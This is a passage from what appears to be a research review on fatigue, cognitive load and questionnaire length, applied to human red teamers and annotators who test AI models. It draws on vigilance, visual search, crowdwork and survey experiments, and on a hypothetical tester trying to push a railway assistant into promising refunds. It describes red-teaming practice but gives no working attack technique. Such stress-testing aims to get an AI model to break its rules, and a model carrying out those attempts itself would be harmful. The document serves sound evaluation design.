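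Researchers could use Anthropic's data to study repetition even without times. They could measure how similar each worker's attempts are to one another, then compare workers paid by the task with the 17 whom Anthropic recruited through another website and paid by the hour. If the hourly workers repeated themselves just as much, being paid by the task would be a less likely explanation for the repetition. But 17 people are too few for a firm answer, and the two websites may attract different kinds of workers.

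The DEF CON exercise is better suited to studying changes within a session, because everyone had 50 minutes and the challenges came in random order. Later challenges were no harder on average, so a drop in success towards the end would suggest fatigue or hurry. The organisers made the conversations available for research, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Researchers would need to know who held each conversation and when. They would also have to account for people skipping challenges they disliked, and for differences between the models, which the dataset does not label by company.

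Comparisons of this kind can't count the attempts that testers didn't make because they were tired. An organiser could estimate that number only by assigning session lengths and breaks at random and paying testers for the full session, however many attempts they made.

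## What experiments show about cognitive load and fatigue

For decades, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on task demands, long monitoring sessions and breaks, mostly with people watching dials, searching images or labelling pictures. Unlike records of past exercises, these experiments can separate the effects of load from those of fatigue. The more closely the tasks resemble writing or judging attacks, the better the results apply to red teamers.

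### Why four chunks does not mean four requirements

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can repeat back about seven unrelated digits, letters or words before they start making mistakes. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit of working memory is closer to four chunks, and that people in many of the older experiments remembered more because they could rehearse the list silently or group its entries. A chunk is whatever a person remembers as one thing. Most Americans can remember the letters F, B, I, C, I and A as two chunks, FBI and CIA, while someone who has never heard of either agency has to remember six.

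A tester may be able to handle more than four requirements, so Ruth's eight were not necessarily twice as many as she could manage. People in memory experiments can no longer see the list, while Ruth's instruction stays on her screen. Rereading it interrupts her thinking, but that is a smaller problem than forgetting. Testers can also combine familiar requirements. "First-time traveller" and "missed a connection" are two separate values in the railway's grid, but Ruth only has to picture one worried person on a platform. For the same reasons, nobody can derive a ceiling such as STAR's five parameters per instruction from Miller's number or Cowan's.

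Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s from experiments on problem solving, offers a better measure of mental load: the number of elements a person has to consider together. The word limit, the persona and the ban on asking outright all constrain the same sentence, so Ruth cannot satisfy one without checking the others. When she marks replies, she can forget each one once she has marked it.

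Sweller distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the task itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how the task is presented. Looking up the railway's refund rule in a separate document adds extraneous load, so showing the rule beside the chat helps Ruth without changing what she is testing.

The theory is weaker on measurement. Researchers often infer load from how hard people say a task was or how badly they did it. The second method is circular, because load is supposed to explain the poor performance. The theory predicts that Ruth's third message is harder to write than her first, but not how many requirements would be too many.

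### Missing what rarely appears

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines late in their shifts. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank clock face and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

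Like the volunteers in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, an annotator who reads harmless transcripts all afternoon is waiting for something that seldom happens. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments vanish quickly, whereas an image in a screening task stays until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays, so an annotator whose attention lapses for a few seconds can reread the paragraph, while Mackworth's volunteers would have missed the signal.

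Experiments on rare targets come closer to annotation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of visual searches, but 30% when one appeared in only 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experts also miss rare targets more often. Mammographers missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common, according to the trade-press article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

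Particular kinds of target can be much rarer than targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches by players of a phone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so their low expectation of seeing them may not explain the whole gap. An annotator would also lack practice at recognising an unfamiliar kind of failure.

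Whether this matters for red teaming depends on how often the system fails. Anthropic's crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of attempts, which is not rare. The most robust model in the 2025 agent competition failed about once in 68 attempts, so a person reading those transcripts would have seen failures at a rate close to that in Wolfe's 1% condition. If the visual results carry over to reading, annotators will miss a larger share of failures as systems get safer, and the systems will look safer than they are. If annotators miss 30% of failures, thirty attempts with no failures found are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, instead of 10%.

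Boredom may be part of the reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, target rarity explained little more once mind wandering was taken into account. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity makes minds wander, which causes misses, and that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

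The evidence for that chain is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The study did not randomly assign mind wandering, and spotting a T may well have led people to remember having paid attention. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often their minds wandered on searches without a T, which made up 90% of the rare group's searches.

The effect is also hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing searchers' responses and having them work in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms. A red-teaming organiser could copy this remedy by planting transcripts with known failures among the real ones and telling annotators afterwards which they had missed. False alarms do less harm here than in radiology, where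 they can lead to biopsies, because a second annotator can reread a flagged transcript. The organiser could also use the planted transcripts to measure how much each annotator misses.

### Asking many questions at once

*Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) tested how many things an annotator can look for at once. Crowdworkers watched videos of people at home, each about 30 seconds long and played at double speed, and ticked the activities they saw. The researchers condensed the full list of 157 activities into 52 main questions with follow-ups. Some workers answered one question per viewing, so covering the list took 52 viewings. Others answered all 52 in a single viewing, and the rest answered a number in between.

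In a first test on 140 videos, recall (the share of the activities in a video that workers ticked) was 56.3% with one question at a time and 45.0% with all 52 at once. It dropped sharply beyond five to seven questions, which Sigurdsson and colleagues connect to Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items. The match is suggestive, but the questions stayed on the page and workers could replay the video, so the test did not measure memory alone.

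The long form was still cheaper. A pass took 1.10 minutes per video instead of 8.61, because workers didn't have to watch the same clip 52 times. For the price of one careful pass, the researchers could pay several workers to each do a hasty one, and count an activity as present if anyone had ticked it. If workers miss things independently, their combined recall follows the same curve as that of Nielsen and Landauer's usability testers. The researchers improved the shorter forms, then ran repeated passes to check.

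| Form and number of passes | Recall | Precision | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question at a time, one pass | 66.7% | 83.0% | 7.1 |
| 5 questions at a time, two passes | 74.8% | 74.6% | 6.2 |
| 52 questions at once, three passes | 76.7% | 83.8% | 3.8 |
| 52 questions at once, five passes | 85.3% | 81.2% | 6.3 |

If five independent passes each found 45% of the activities, together they would find 95%. The actual result was 85%, which suggests that workers tended to miss the same activities, much as testers who think alike find the same failures.

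Two smaller experiments are relevant to the design of annotation forms. When the researchers made workers answer yes or no to each of 26 questions, instead of ticking only what they saw, recall fell from 63.3% to 55.7% and the work took longer. The other experiment used a three-question form on which nearly every correct answer was no. The researchers repeated questions whose answer they knew was yes until about a third of the answers were positive. Recall rose from 53.2% to 57.9%, and precision and speed also improved. This supports planting known failures, although the original problem was partly different, because workers who faced a long run of noes seem to have become nervous and ticked things that were not there.

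Annotators who judge transcripts are in a similar position to these workers, because reading a long conversation takes far more effort than answering one more question. The advantage of the long form grew with the length of the video, so it could be larger still for a transcript that takes five minutes to read. An organiser who wants to check for 20 harms should probably ask about all of them together and give the transcript to several annotators separately.

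Testers, unlike annotators, must meet all their requirements at once. If Ruth met each of her eight requirements 95% of the time, and her lapses were independent, she would meet all eight in only 66% of attempts. A second tester cannot go back and shorten her third message, whereas a second annotator can tick a harm that the first overlooked. Splitting up the work may help testers more than adding a second person. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues divided arithmetic, sorting and transcription jobs into small steps, and found that people took longer overall but produced better work and coped better with interruptions. An organiser can relieve a tester of marking and word counts, but not of the persona and the plan, which shape every sentence.

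Annotators also miss things in routine annotation. Language experts at Duolingo had labelled short sentences for what they revealed about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) compared those labels with revised ones in *WhoSaidIt*. Precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5, meaning the experts had missed about half of the sentences that carried the label after revision. One annotator looking for sentences that suggested a vegetarian speaker missed the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

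The true omission rate was probably lower, because Gao and colleagues chose many sentences on which a language model had disagreed with the annotators. They had also expanded the guidelines, so some apparent omissions may have been correct under the old ones.

### Tired workers and workers who leave

Annotation projects that last for weeks can reveal slower changes. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral or one of two categories for unclear cases. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret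 as a sign that the students were labelling on autopilot.

Those runs are short enough for chance to matter. If labels come in random order, the average run length is 1/(1 − Σp²), where each p is the share of one label. The final dataset was 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives 1.62. A batch that was 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would give 1.85 even if the annotators were not tired. A change in the tweets is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all three students labelled the same tweets and one student's runs grew much less steadily than the others', but it is hard to say more with only three people.

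The time between the students' labels predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers measured. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The later batches had the longest gaps and coincided with tests and the end of the semester. Fatigue, exams and a gradual drift in how each student understood "negative" could each have caused the decline in agreement. Labelling speed was a poor warning sign, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off.

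Fatigue may also affect some kinds of thinking more than others. In *Beyond Literacy*, Falessi, Golia and colleagues (2026) gave 1,083 people 32 questions about eight charts, shown in random order, in a session of about an hour. Between the first chart and the last, people got worse at naming the type of chart but stayed equally good at reading information from the chart. Naming a chart means retrieving a term from memory, and red teamers probably rely on retrieval more when they devise an attack than when they judge a reply with the rule in view. However, people had to type the chart names but could choose their other answers from a list, so they may just have grown tired of typing.

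Results from much larger datasets are more reassuring. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The busiest 1% of workers who described images each worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them. Accuracy in checking other people's answers rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, and workers became about 25% faster at it.

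Tired and weak workers may have left before their decline could show. The 100-task minimum kept 25% of the people who described images and only about 5% of those in each of the other two jobs, so the remaining workers were probably unusually suited to the work. But departures cannot explain why the remaining workers' accuracy barely fell over weeks or months, because Hata and colleagues followed each person from their first task to their last.

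The study is less informative about changes within a single day. Workers chose when to start and stop, and the researchers tracked each person across their whole time on the job rather than within each session. If performance fell between the first hour and the fourth but recovered overnight, these averages could miss it. Hata and colleagues suggest that people took breaks or quit when they felt tired, which a red teamer on a fixed shift may be unable to do.

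Their follow-up experiment shows that weak workers do leave under some conditions. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a task with a rejection threshold of either 96% or 70% accuracy, and showed some of them their current rating. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so workers were not lowering their effort to the minimum. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped after falling below it. These workers seem to have left to avoid rejection, though the researchers did not measure how tired they were.

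Accuracy may be the wrong measure for testers, because annotators can stay accurate while their work becomes more repetitive. Hata and colleagues also measured the share of two-word sequences in consecutive tasks that were unique. It fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions and answers. A small minority of workers eventually wrote generic sentences that fitted almost any picture. A description such as "The sky is blue" can still be correct the hundredth time a worker writes it, but Ruth's hundredth message about the claim form would add almost nothing to coverage.

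### What short breaks change

Two related studies tested very short breaks in crowdwork. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, gave 270 workers enough of one of three tasks to last at least an hour. Some had no breaks, some occasionally got a comic to read, and some got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at even odds.

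The effect of the breaks depended on the task. The researchers' statistical model implies that workers who rated Wikipedia articles did about three times as many tasks with the game as without breaks, and about four and a half times as many with the comic. When workers had to decide whether two database entries described the same thing, only the comic clearly helped. When they identified the subjects of images in quick succession, the game more than halved the number of tasks they did. Rzeszotarski and colleagues think the game distracted people from work that was already fast and easy. Accuracy did not change significantly in any task.

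Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, followed this up by giving workers games and comics between long stretches of monotonous work. *TruEyes* (2022), a paper on crowdsourced labelling, reports that these workers stayed longer and worked faster with no change in quality.

Unchanged quality is hard to interpret because breaks also changed who was still working. A bored worker who would otherwise have quit might do another 20 tasks after seeing a comic, and those tasks enter the average. Breaks could therefore improve each person's work without raising the average, or they could equally just make the job more pleasant. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare people who all worked for the same length of time.

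For red teamers, the timing of a break probably matters more than its content. A comic shown between conversations is harmless, but one shown before Ruth's third message could make her forget her plan. An organiser should let testers finish an attempt before a break.

### An experiment on red teamers

None of these experiments varied session length or instruction complexity for people writing attacks. The railway could run one that varies both, but if it gave half the testers three requirements and the other half eight, the first group might succeed more often simply because they were allowed to ask for a refund outright. So the two groups need the same restrictions on their messages but different amounts to keep in mind. One group would count its own words, mark each reply and look up the refund rule in a separate document. For the other group, software would count the words, annotators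 would mark the replies, and the rule would appear beside the chat.

Each tester would make 30 attempts, which takes 5.8 hours at STAR's pace. A random half of each group would make them all in one day with only a lunch break, and the rest would make ten on each of three days. Comparing attempts 21 to 30 would hold practice constant, because every tester would already have made 20. The three-day testers may also think of new ideas overnight, so the comparison would measure the full benefit of spreading out the work, not just the benefit of less fatigue.

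The railway would have to keep the assistant unchanged throughout the experiment and randomize the order of cells for each tester. Annotators would read the transcripts in shuffled order, without knowing who wrote them or when, and some transcripts would contain planted failures. Testers would receive full pay even if they stopped early, and the analysis would keep everyone in their randomly assigned group. Besides successes, the railway should count distinct kinds of failure and measure how similar each tester's attempts are, since testers could repeat themselves more while their success rate stays level.

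Nobody knows how large an effect to plan for. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated tired annotators by assuming that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% or 4%, but did not measure the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 30% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level, the railway would need about 1,250 independent attempts per group. But attempts by the same tester resemble each other. If each tester makes 30 attempts and the correlation between them is 0.05, the railway would need 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as many, or about 3,060 per group.

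Comparing the two levels of load would therefore take about 204 testers and 1,180 hours, which is less time than STAR's testers spent. Comparing session lengths would take about 360 testers and 2,100 hours, because it uses only each tester's last ten attempts. Finding out whether load makes fatigue worse would take even more testers.

All this assumes an assistant that fails often. If it failed only once in 68 attempts, as the most robust model in the agent competition did, detecting the same proportional drop would take about 35,000 attempts per group, even if every attempt were independent. The railway would therefore have to test fatigue on a weaker system, although fatigue probably matters most in the long searches that strong systems require. For those searches, researchers could measure how long each expert takes to find the first failure, but an expert who needs seven hours would yield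 only one measurement per working day.

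## What survey research shows about items per respondent

The railway's experiment would be new for red teamers, but survey researchers have tested questionnaire length on respondents for decades. They measure length in items, each of which is one question put to one person, and want to know how many someone can answer before the answers get worse. Red-team organisers have much the same question about attempts.

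### Answers that are good enough

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick used the idea of satisficing to explain why people give careless answers in surveys. To answer "How often did you eat fruit last month?" carefully, a respondent has to understand the question, search their memory, turn what they find into an estimate and choose the option that fits best. A satisficing respondent rushes or skips some of these steps, and in the extreme case picks any option that looks reasonable. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is difficult and when respondents are less able or less motivated to answer it well.

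Easily counted signs of low effort include giving the same answer to every question on a page (straight-lining), skipping questions, writing shorter answers to open-ended questions, and leaving before the end. Each can also have another explanation, since someone who ticks "agree" ten times may agree with all ten statements.

False answers are harder to spot. If a survey asks whether respondents bought clothes last month, and every "yes" leads to six more questions about what they paid, they can learn that "no" is quicker. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which people gave incorrect answers to make a survey less work.

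Ruth has the same incentive. If she marks a reply as a failure, she has to write a report, but if she marks it as acceptable, she can go straight to the next instruction. When the assistant writes that she "should have" her money within ten days, Ruth may mark the reply as acceptable because she is tired. The railway would then record no failure and think its assistant safer than it is. A bonus for successful attacks gives her the opposite incentive, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. The railway could ask for a short note after every attempt, whatever the result, although this would leave less time for attacks.

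### What happens as questionnaires get longer

In 1978, 1,050 American high school seniors in nine schools filled in a long questionnaire. Herzog and Bachman compared their answers with those of large national samples of seniors who had filled in one of five shorter questionnaires. The students were more likely to give identical answers to items in large sets late in the long questionnaire. Students at the nine schools may differ from students nationally, so length may not explain all of the difference.

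Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people at random that a web questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and shuffled its blocks of questions so that a block that came early for one person came late for another. According to Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, 75%, 65% and 62% of people started it, respectively. People answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly. Practice could explain the speed, but it is less likely to explain the shorter answers to open questions.

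The most detailed evidence on long sessions comes from *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022), a study of household interviews in rural Liberia and Malawi. The researchers interviewed about 5,600 people, most of them twice, for around two and a half hours each time. Every interview began with the same sections on the household and its farming, followed by three modules in random order, so the timing of a given question varied by up to about half an hour.

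Some questions were open-ended, such as how many times the respondent had given money to others in the past month. For four of the five open-ended topics, people reported 26% to 64% fewer items for each extra hour of delay. For other questions, the interviewer read out a fixed list, such as about 35 foods, and asked about each one. In four of the nine categories, people were 10% to 19% less likely to report an item after an extra hour, and the other five showed no clear change. A half-hour delay, closer to what the researchers tested, would have about half these effects.

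If the difference between open questions and lists carries over to red teaming, the performance of testers who have to invent attacks will decline more over time than that of annotators who check replies against a list of harms. Jeong and colleagues warn that they did not assign question types at random, so the topics may explain part of the difference. For example, people may forget a small gift more easily than a meal.

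Jeong and colleagues also tried to find out whether respondents were tired or had learned that "no" is quicker. They randomized the order of questions in phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes with people who had already answered many rounds of the same survey. These people knew from the start which answers led to more questions, so if they were only avoiding follow-ups, they should have done so equally throughout. Their answers still declined during the interview, which points to mental effort. But respondents also left out things that are hard to forget, such as livestock, which looks more like a choice. The researchers conclude that both may contribute.

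Other randomized studies have found mixed results. *Are we done yet?* reports that in Ghana, moving a household member back by one place in the interview reduced the number of that person's reported activities by 2.2%. Jeong and colleagues cite a phone survey in Ethiopia in which a 15-minute delay reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8% to 17%. They also cite a study of Kenyan farmers that found no effect of time.

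Hanson and colleagues found little harm from a longer questionnaire in Austria. They sent 4,000 households a version of the European Social Survey with either 182 or 274 questions. They announced that it would take 35 or 50 minutes, but both versions took about ten minutes longer. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one. Among 121 questions that both versions asked of everyone, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the short version and 3.4 in the long one, a difference well within chance. In a set of 21 questions near the end, people varied their answers about equally in both versions.

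This result is compatible with the findings from Liberia and Malawi, because Hanson and colleagues compared two long questionnaires, and any drop in quality by minute 35 would appear in both groups. The Austrian respondents could also take a break and return later, which is harder with an interviewer present.

### Why there is no universal maximum

Members of two German online panels said a survey should ideally take 10 to 15 minutes and at most 20 to 28, according to Hanson and colleagues, who cite Revilla and Hoehne (2020). A third of the Austrian households nevertheless filled in a questionnaire that took about an hour, and people in Malawi answered questions for nearly three hours. Stated limits therefore predict little about what people will do under other conditions.

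Pay is one of those conditions. Every household in the Austrian survey received €5 in advance and was promised €10 or €25 more. In *SURVEYMAN*, Tosch and Berger (2014) quote a Mechanical Turk worker who reports rushing through badly paid surveys, taking care only to pass the attention checks, and giving more thought to fairly paid ones.

Austrians who answered on paper skipped more than twice as many questions as those who answered online, a far bigger difference than between the longer and shorter questionnaires. A questionnaire's subject may matter as much as its length. Hanson and colleagues describe a review of 25 comparisons of paper questionnaires, and only six of those comparisons found significantly lower response rates for the longer version. Announcing the length also has an effect. Sandelin (2022) notes in *Effects of questionnaire length* that several web studies found no link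 between length and participation when people did not know the length beforehand.

Researchers have not found a sudden drop in quality that could serve as a limit either. In the data from Liberia and Malawi, a straight line described the decline reasonably well, but the random ordering began only about an hour and a half into the interview, so the analysis could have missed an earlier change. If quality declines gradually, the best stopping point depends on how much it costs to start again with a new person.

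Suppose a railway tester finds failures at a rate that falls by a tenth of its starting value every hour. After t hours, the total is proportional to t − 0.05t². If briefing a new tester takes s hours, the railway gets the most from its paid time when it maximises

(t − 0.05t²) / (t + s)

With a 15-minute briefing, the best session length is two hours. With a one-hour briefing, it is about three hours and 35 minutes, even though testers tire at the same rate. The rate of decline is invented. The same reasoning applies to any steady decline, but it ignores harm to the tester, which may be a good reason to stop sooner.

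### Thirty choices and forty features

The most encouraging results come from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented options described in a table, such as two candidates for president who differ in age, religion and policy. A computer sets the features at random, so researchers can calculate how much each one changes a candidate's chance of being chosen. If people stop reading the table, these effects should shrink.

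In 2015, researchers paid 4,921 people on Mechanical Turk $1.25 each to make 30 choices between candidates in a row. A candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26.3 percentage points in the first choice, 23.8 in the second and 23.3 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 18.6 points to 15.2 and then 14.0. Most of the decline came straight after the first choice, which is too early for fatigue. If tired respondents had looked only at party, the effect of education should have faded much more, but it fell by only 1.2 points between the second choice and the thirtieth. Another 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel gave similar results.

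Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues then varied the number of features in *Beyond the breaking point?* (2019). They showed people pairs of US Senate candidates with four important features and up to 35 irrelevant ones, such as the name of a famous relative. On Mechanical Turk, sharing a candidate's party raised the chance of choosing that candidate by 19.8 percentage points with no irrelevant features and by at least 14.7 points with them. People can evidently find the features that matter to them in a table of almost 40 rows.

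Respondents did worse when the extra features mattered. In a second experiment, people chose between hotel rooms, and the extra features were things a guest might care about, such as pillow material. An ocean view raised a room's chance of being chosen by 17.5 percentage points with no extra features, 14.1 with six and 8.2 with 18. The effect of paid internet fell by more than half.

Bansak and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to satisficing, but even perfectly attentive respondents would base fewer choices on the view once they had 18 other features to weigh. Respondents also rated each room separately, and the ratings followed a similar pattern, so competition between features is probably not the whole explanation. However, they may still have compared each room with the one beside it when rating it.

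The hotel experiment is the better guide to Ruth's instruction because she can't ignore a requirement, whereas voters are free to disregard a famous relative. But a tester who overlooks the word limit has broken an instruction, while hotel guests can overlook the pillows and still make a valid choice.

Factorial vignettes resemble testers' instructions even more closely. In these surveys, people read short descriptions of, for example, an employee's age, job and salary, and judge whether the pay is fair. A computer varies several details to produce each version. Testers who receive parameterised instructions also read nearly the same text repeatedly, with a few values changed. Familiar wording takes less effort to read, but changed details are easier to miss, so an organiser could highlight the values that differ from the previous instruction.

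The main difference is that a survey respondent only has to rate a vignette after reading it, while a tester has to turn the description into a conversation. Evidence that people can read 30 descriptions attentively therefore doesn't show that they can carry out 30 test conversations.

### Giving each person only part of the questionnaire

Researchers who don't want to drop questions can give each respondent only some of them, a method called split questionnaire design or matrix sampling. According to *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length* (Peytchev and Peytcheva, 2017), researchers were giving different versions to different people as early as 1951. In 1995, Raghunathan and Grizzle proposed pairing such versions with a statistical method for filling in the missing answers.

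In the three-form design, a questionnaire of 120 items has four blocks of 30, called X, A, B and C. Everyone answers X. A computer randomly gives each person A and B, A and C, or B and C, so everyone answers 90 items. Blocks A, B and C each reach two-thirds of the sample, but any two of them appear together on only one form, so only a third of the sample answers both.

With 900 respondents, the researcher loses some precision before filling in any missing answers, because the standard error grows in proportion to 1/√n as the number of answers, n, falls. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample.

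| What the researcher estimates | People who answered | Standard error compared with 900 full questionnaires | Compared with 675 full questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of an item in X | 900 | The same | 13% smaller |
| Average of an item in A, B or C | 600 | 22% larger | 6% larger |
| Link between an item in X and one in A | 600 | 22% larger | 6% larger |
| Link between an item in A and one in B | 300 | 73% larger | 50% larger |

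The last column is the fairer comparison if cost depends on the number of answers, because 675 people answering 120 items give the same 81,000 answers as 900 people answering 90. On that basis, the design makes estimates of averages slightly worse and estimates of some of the links between items much worse. Of the 7,140 possible pairs of items, 2,700 combine items from two different rotated blocks. Nobody answers A, B and C together, so the data contain no direct evidence on how three items, one from each block, are jointly related.

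Multiple imputation recovers part of the loss. A statistical model predicts each missing answer from the answers a person did give, adding random variation to reflect its uncertainty. It does this several times, producing several complete datasets. The variance of the final estimate is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where m is the number of datasets, W is the average variance within one dataset and B is the variance between their estimates. If answers about fruit predict answers about vegetables well, B is small and the researcher loses little. If they predict nothing, imputation can't restore the missing information.

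Survey designers also have to decide which questions to put in the same block. A model predicts missing answers best when related questions are in different blocks, but respondents find a questionnaire easier to follow when each topic is kept in one block. GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025) describes research on reconciling good questionnaire design with accurate estimates.

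### Do shorter forms improve the answers?

Peytchev and Peytcheva used an experiment in which six questions about diet and exercise came either 2.7 or 10.2 minutes into a web survey of about 18 minutes. People rated their habits from 1 (much less than I should) to 7 (much more than I should). The average rating for eating vegetables was 4.63 when the question came early and 3.92 when it came late. The early answers also explained more of the variation in body mass index (25% compared with 17%), which suggests they were more accurate.

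To imitate a split questionnaire, the researchers took the 363 people who had answered early, deleted the answers of a random third and imputed the missing answers 25 times. The average error in the six means was 0.06 points, compared with 0.39 for the late questions. But the imputed data explained only 18% of the differences in body mass index, hardly more than the late answers did. A different imputation method raised this to 22%.

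The test favours the split design. Peytchev and Peytcheva measured its error against the full answers of the same 363 people, so any reasonable imputation would have come close to the right averages. They also assumed that a split questionnaire could ask every question early. If a split shortened this survey by a third, the last questions would still come at about minute 12, which is later than the late questions in the experiment. Seven and a half minutes is also a short time to become tired, and the questions in between may have changed how people thought about their diet.

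Experiments that gave people shorter forms have had mixed results. Sarraf and Jony (2026), in *Improving College Student Survey Response Rates*, describe an automobile survey in which splitting a 30-minute questionnaire nearly halved the number of poor-quality responses. In their own experiment, they invited about 63,000 American students who had ignored an earlier survey to complete either a 109-question form or a short form of 14 to 20 questions. The average response rate among final-year students was 4.6% for the short forms and 3.0% for the long one. The long form still produced more answers in total. If everyone who responded had finished, 1,000 invitations would have yielded at most 920 answers from the short forms and 3,270 from the long one.

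Hanson and colleagues report that splitting the form had little effect on response rates in the 2017 European Values Study. *Modular Survey Design* describes an experiment in which researchers asked each person to answer a survey in two parts. More people failed to respond than when they received the whole survey at once, and measurement error did not fall. Each new request gives people another chance to say no, so an organiser who spreads ten hours of red teaming over five days should expect some testers not to come back, and should check whether those who leave differ from those who stay.

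### From respondents to annotators

Annotators closely resemble survey respondents because both read something and choose an answer from a list. Kern and colleagues therefore argue that the design of an annotation form should affect the labels, just as the wording and order of questions affect survey answers. They recruited 917 annotators to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five ways of showing the same 3,000 tweets, and each person judged up to 50 tweets.

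| How annotators gave the two labels | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

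Annotators marked the fewest tweets when both labels were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this arrangement is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. AI models trained on the one-screen labels were the least accurate at predicting offensive language across all the test data.

When annotators went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they used each label less in the second round than other annotators did in the first. The share of tweets labeled offensive was 54.4% in the second round and 59.0% in the first. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one possible reason for differences between these two arrangements. Fatigue would fit the decline in long surveys, but annotators in the second round had also already judged the same tweets. Someone who has just decided that a tweet isn't hate speech may be more likely to call it inoffensive, even if they aren't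 tired.

In the tweet study, which had only two labels, people gave more positive answers to separate questions than to a list to tick. Sigurdsson and colleagues found the opposite with 26 questions about a video. The two results are compatible if a separate question makes people consider a label they might otherwise overlook, but a long series of questions tires them. Sigurdsson's team could also check answers against the video, whereas there is no agreed truth about which tweets are offensive, so the higher percentages from separate questions are not necessarily better.

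Form design therefore matters for any attack success rate that depends on human judgment. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before and after a safety update, and annotators mark 59% of attempts as failures the first time and 52% the second. If the form also changed between tests, that could account for the drop, since a change from two screens to one made about as much difference for identical tweets. The developer should keep the form the same, or have annotators judge some of the old transcripts again on the new form.

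### From annotators to testers

Testers share some of the conditions that make survey respondents satisfice. Many do repetitive work for a fixed payment, and careful attempts are hard to tell from careless ones. The crowdworkers who reused a template to insult one target after another behaved much like respondents who straight-line.

However, the number of items a respondent can handle doesn't show how many attempts a tester can make, because an attempt takes much longer. The questionnaire that Sarraf and Jony used takes about 15 minutes for 109 questions, or roughly eight seconds each. At STAR's pace, one attempt takes as long as 84 of those questions. The conjoint experiments, with their 30 quick choices, are therefore more relevant to annotators who judge short replies than to testers.

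Respondents also usually report facts that already exist, such as whether they ate fruit last week, and may leave some out when tired, whereas Ruth has to invent each attack. She may run out of ideas while she is still alert, or get a new one from the assistant's last reply. That reply also gives her a reason to continue, while most questionnaires give the same dull response to every answer. These differences could make testers tire sooner or later than respondents do, and survey experiments can't show which.

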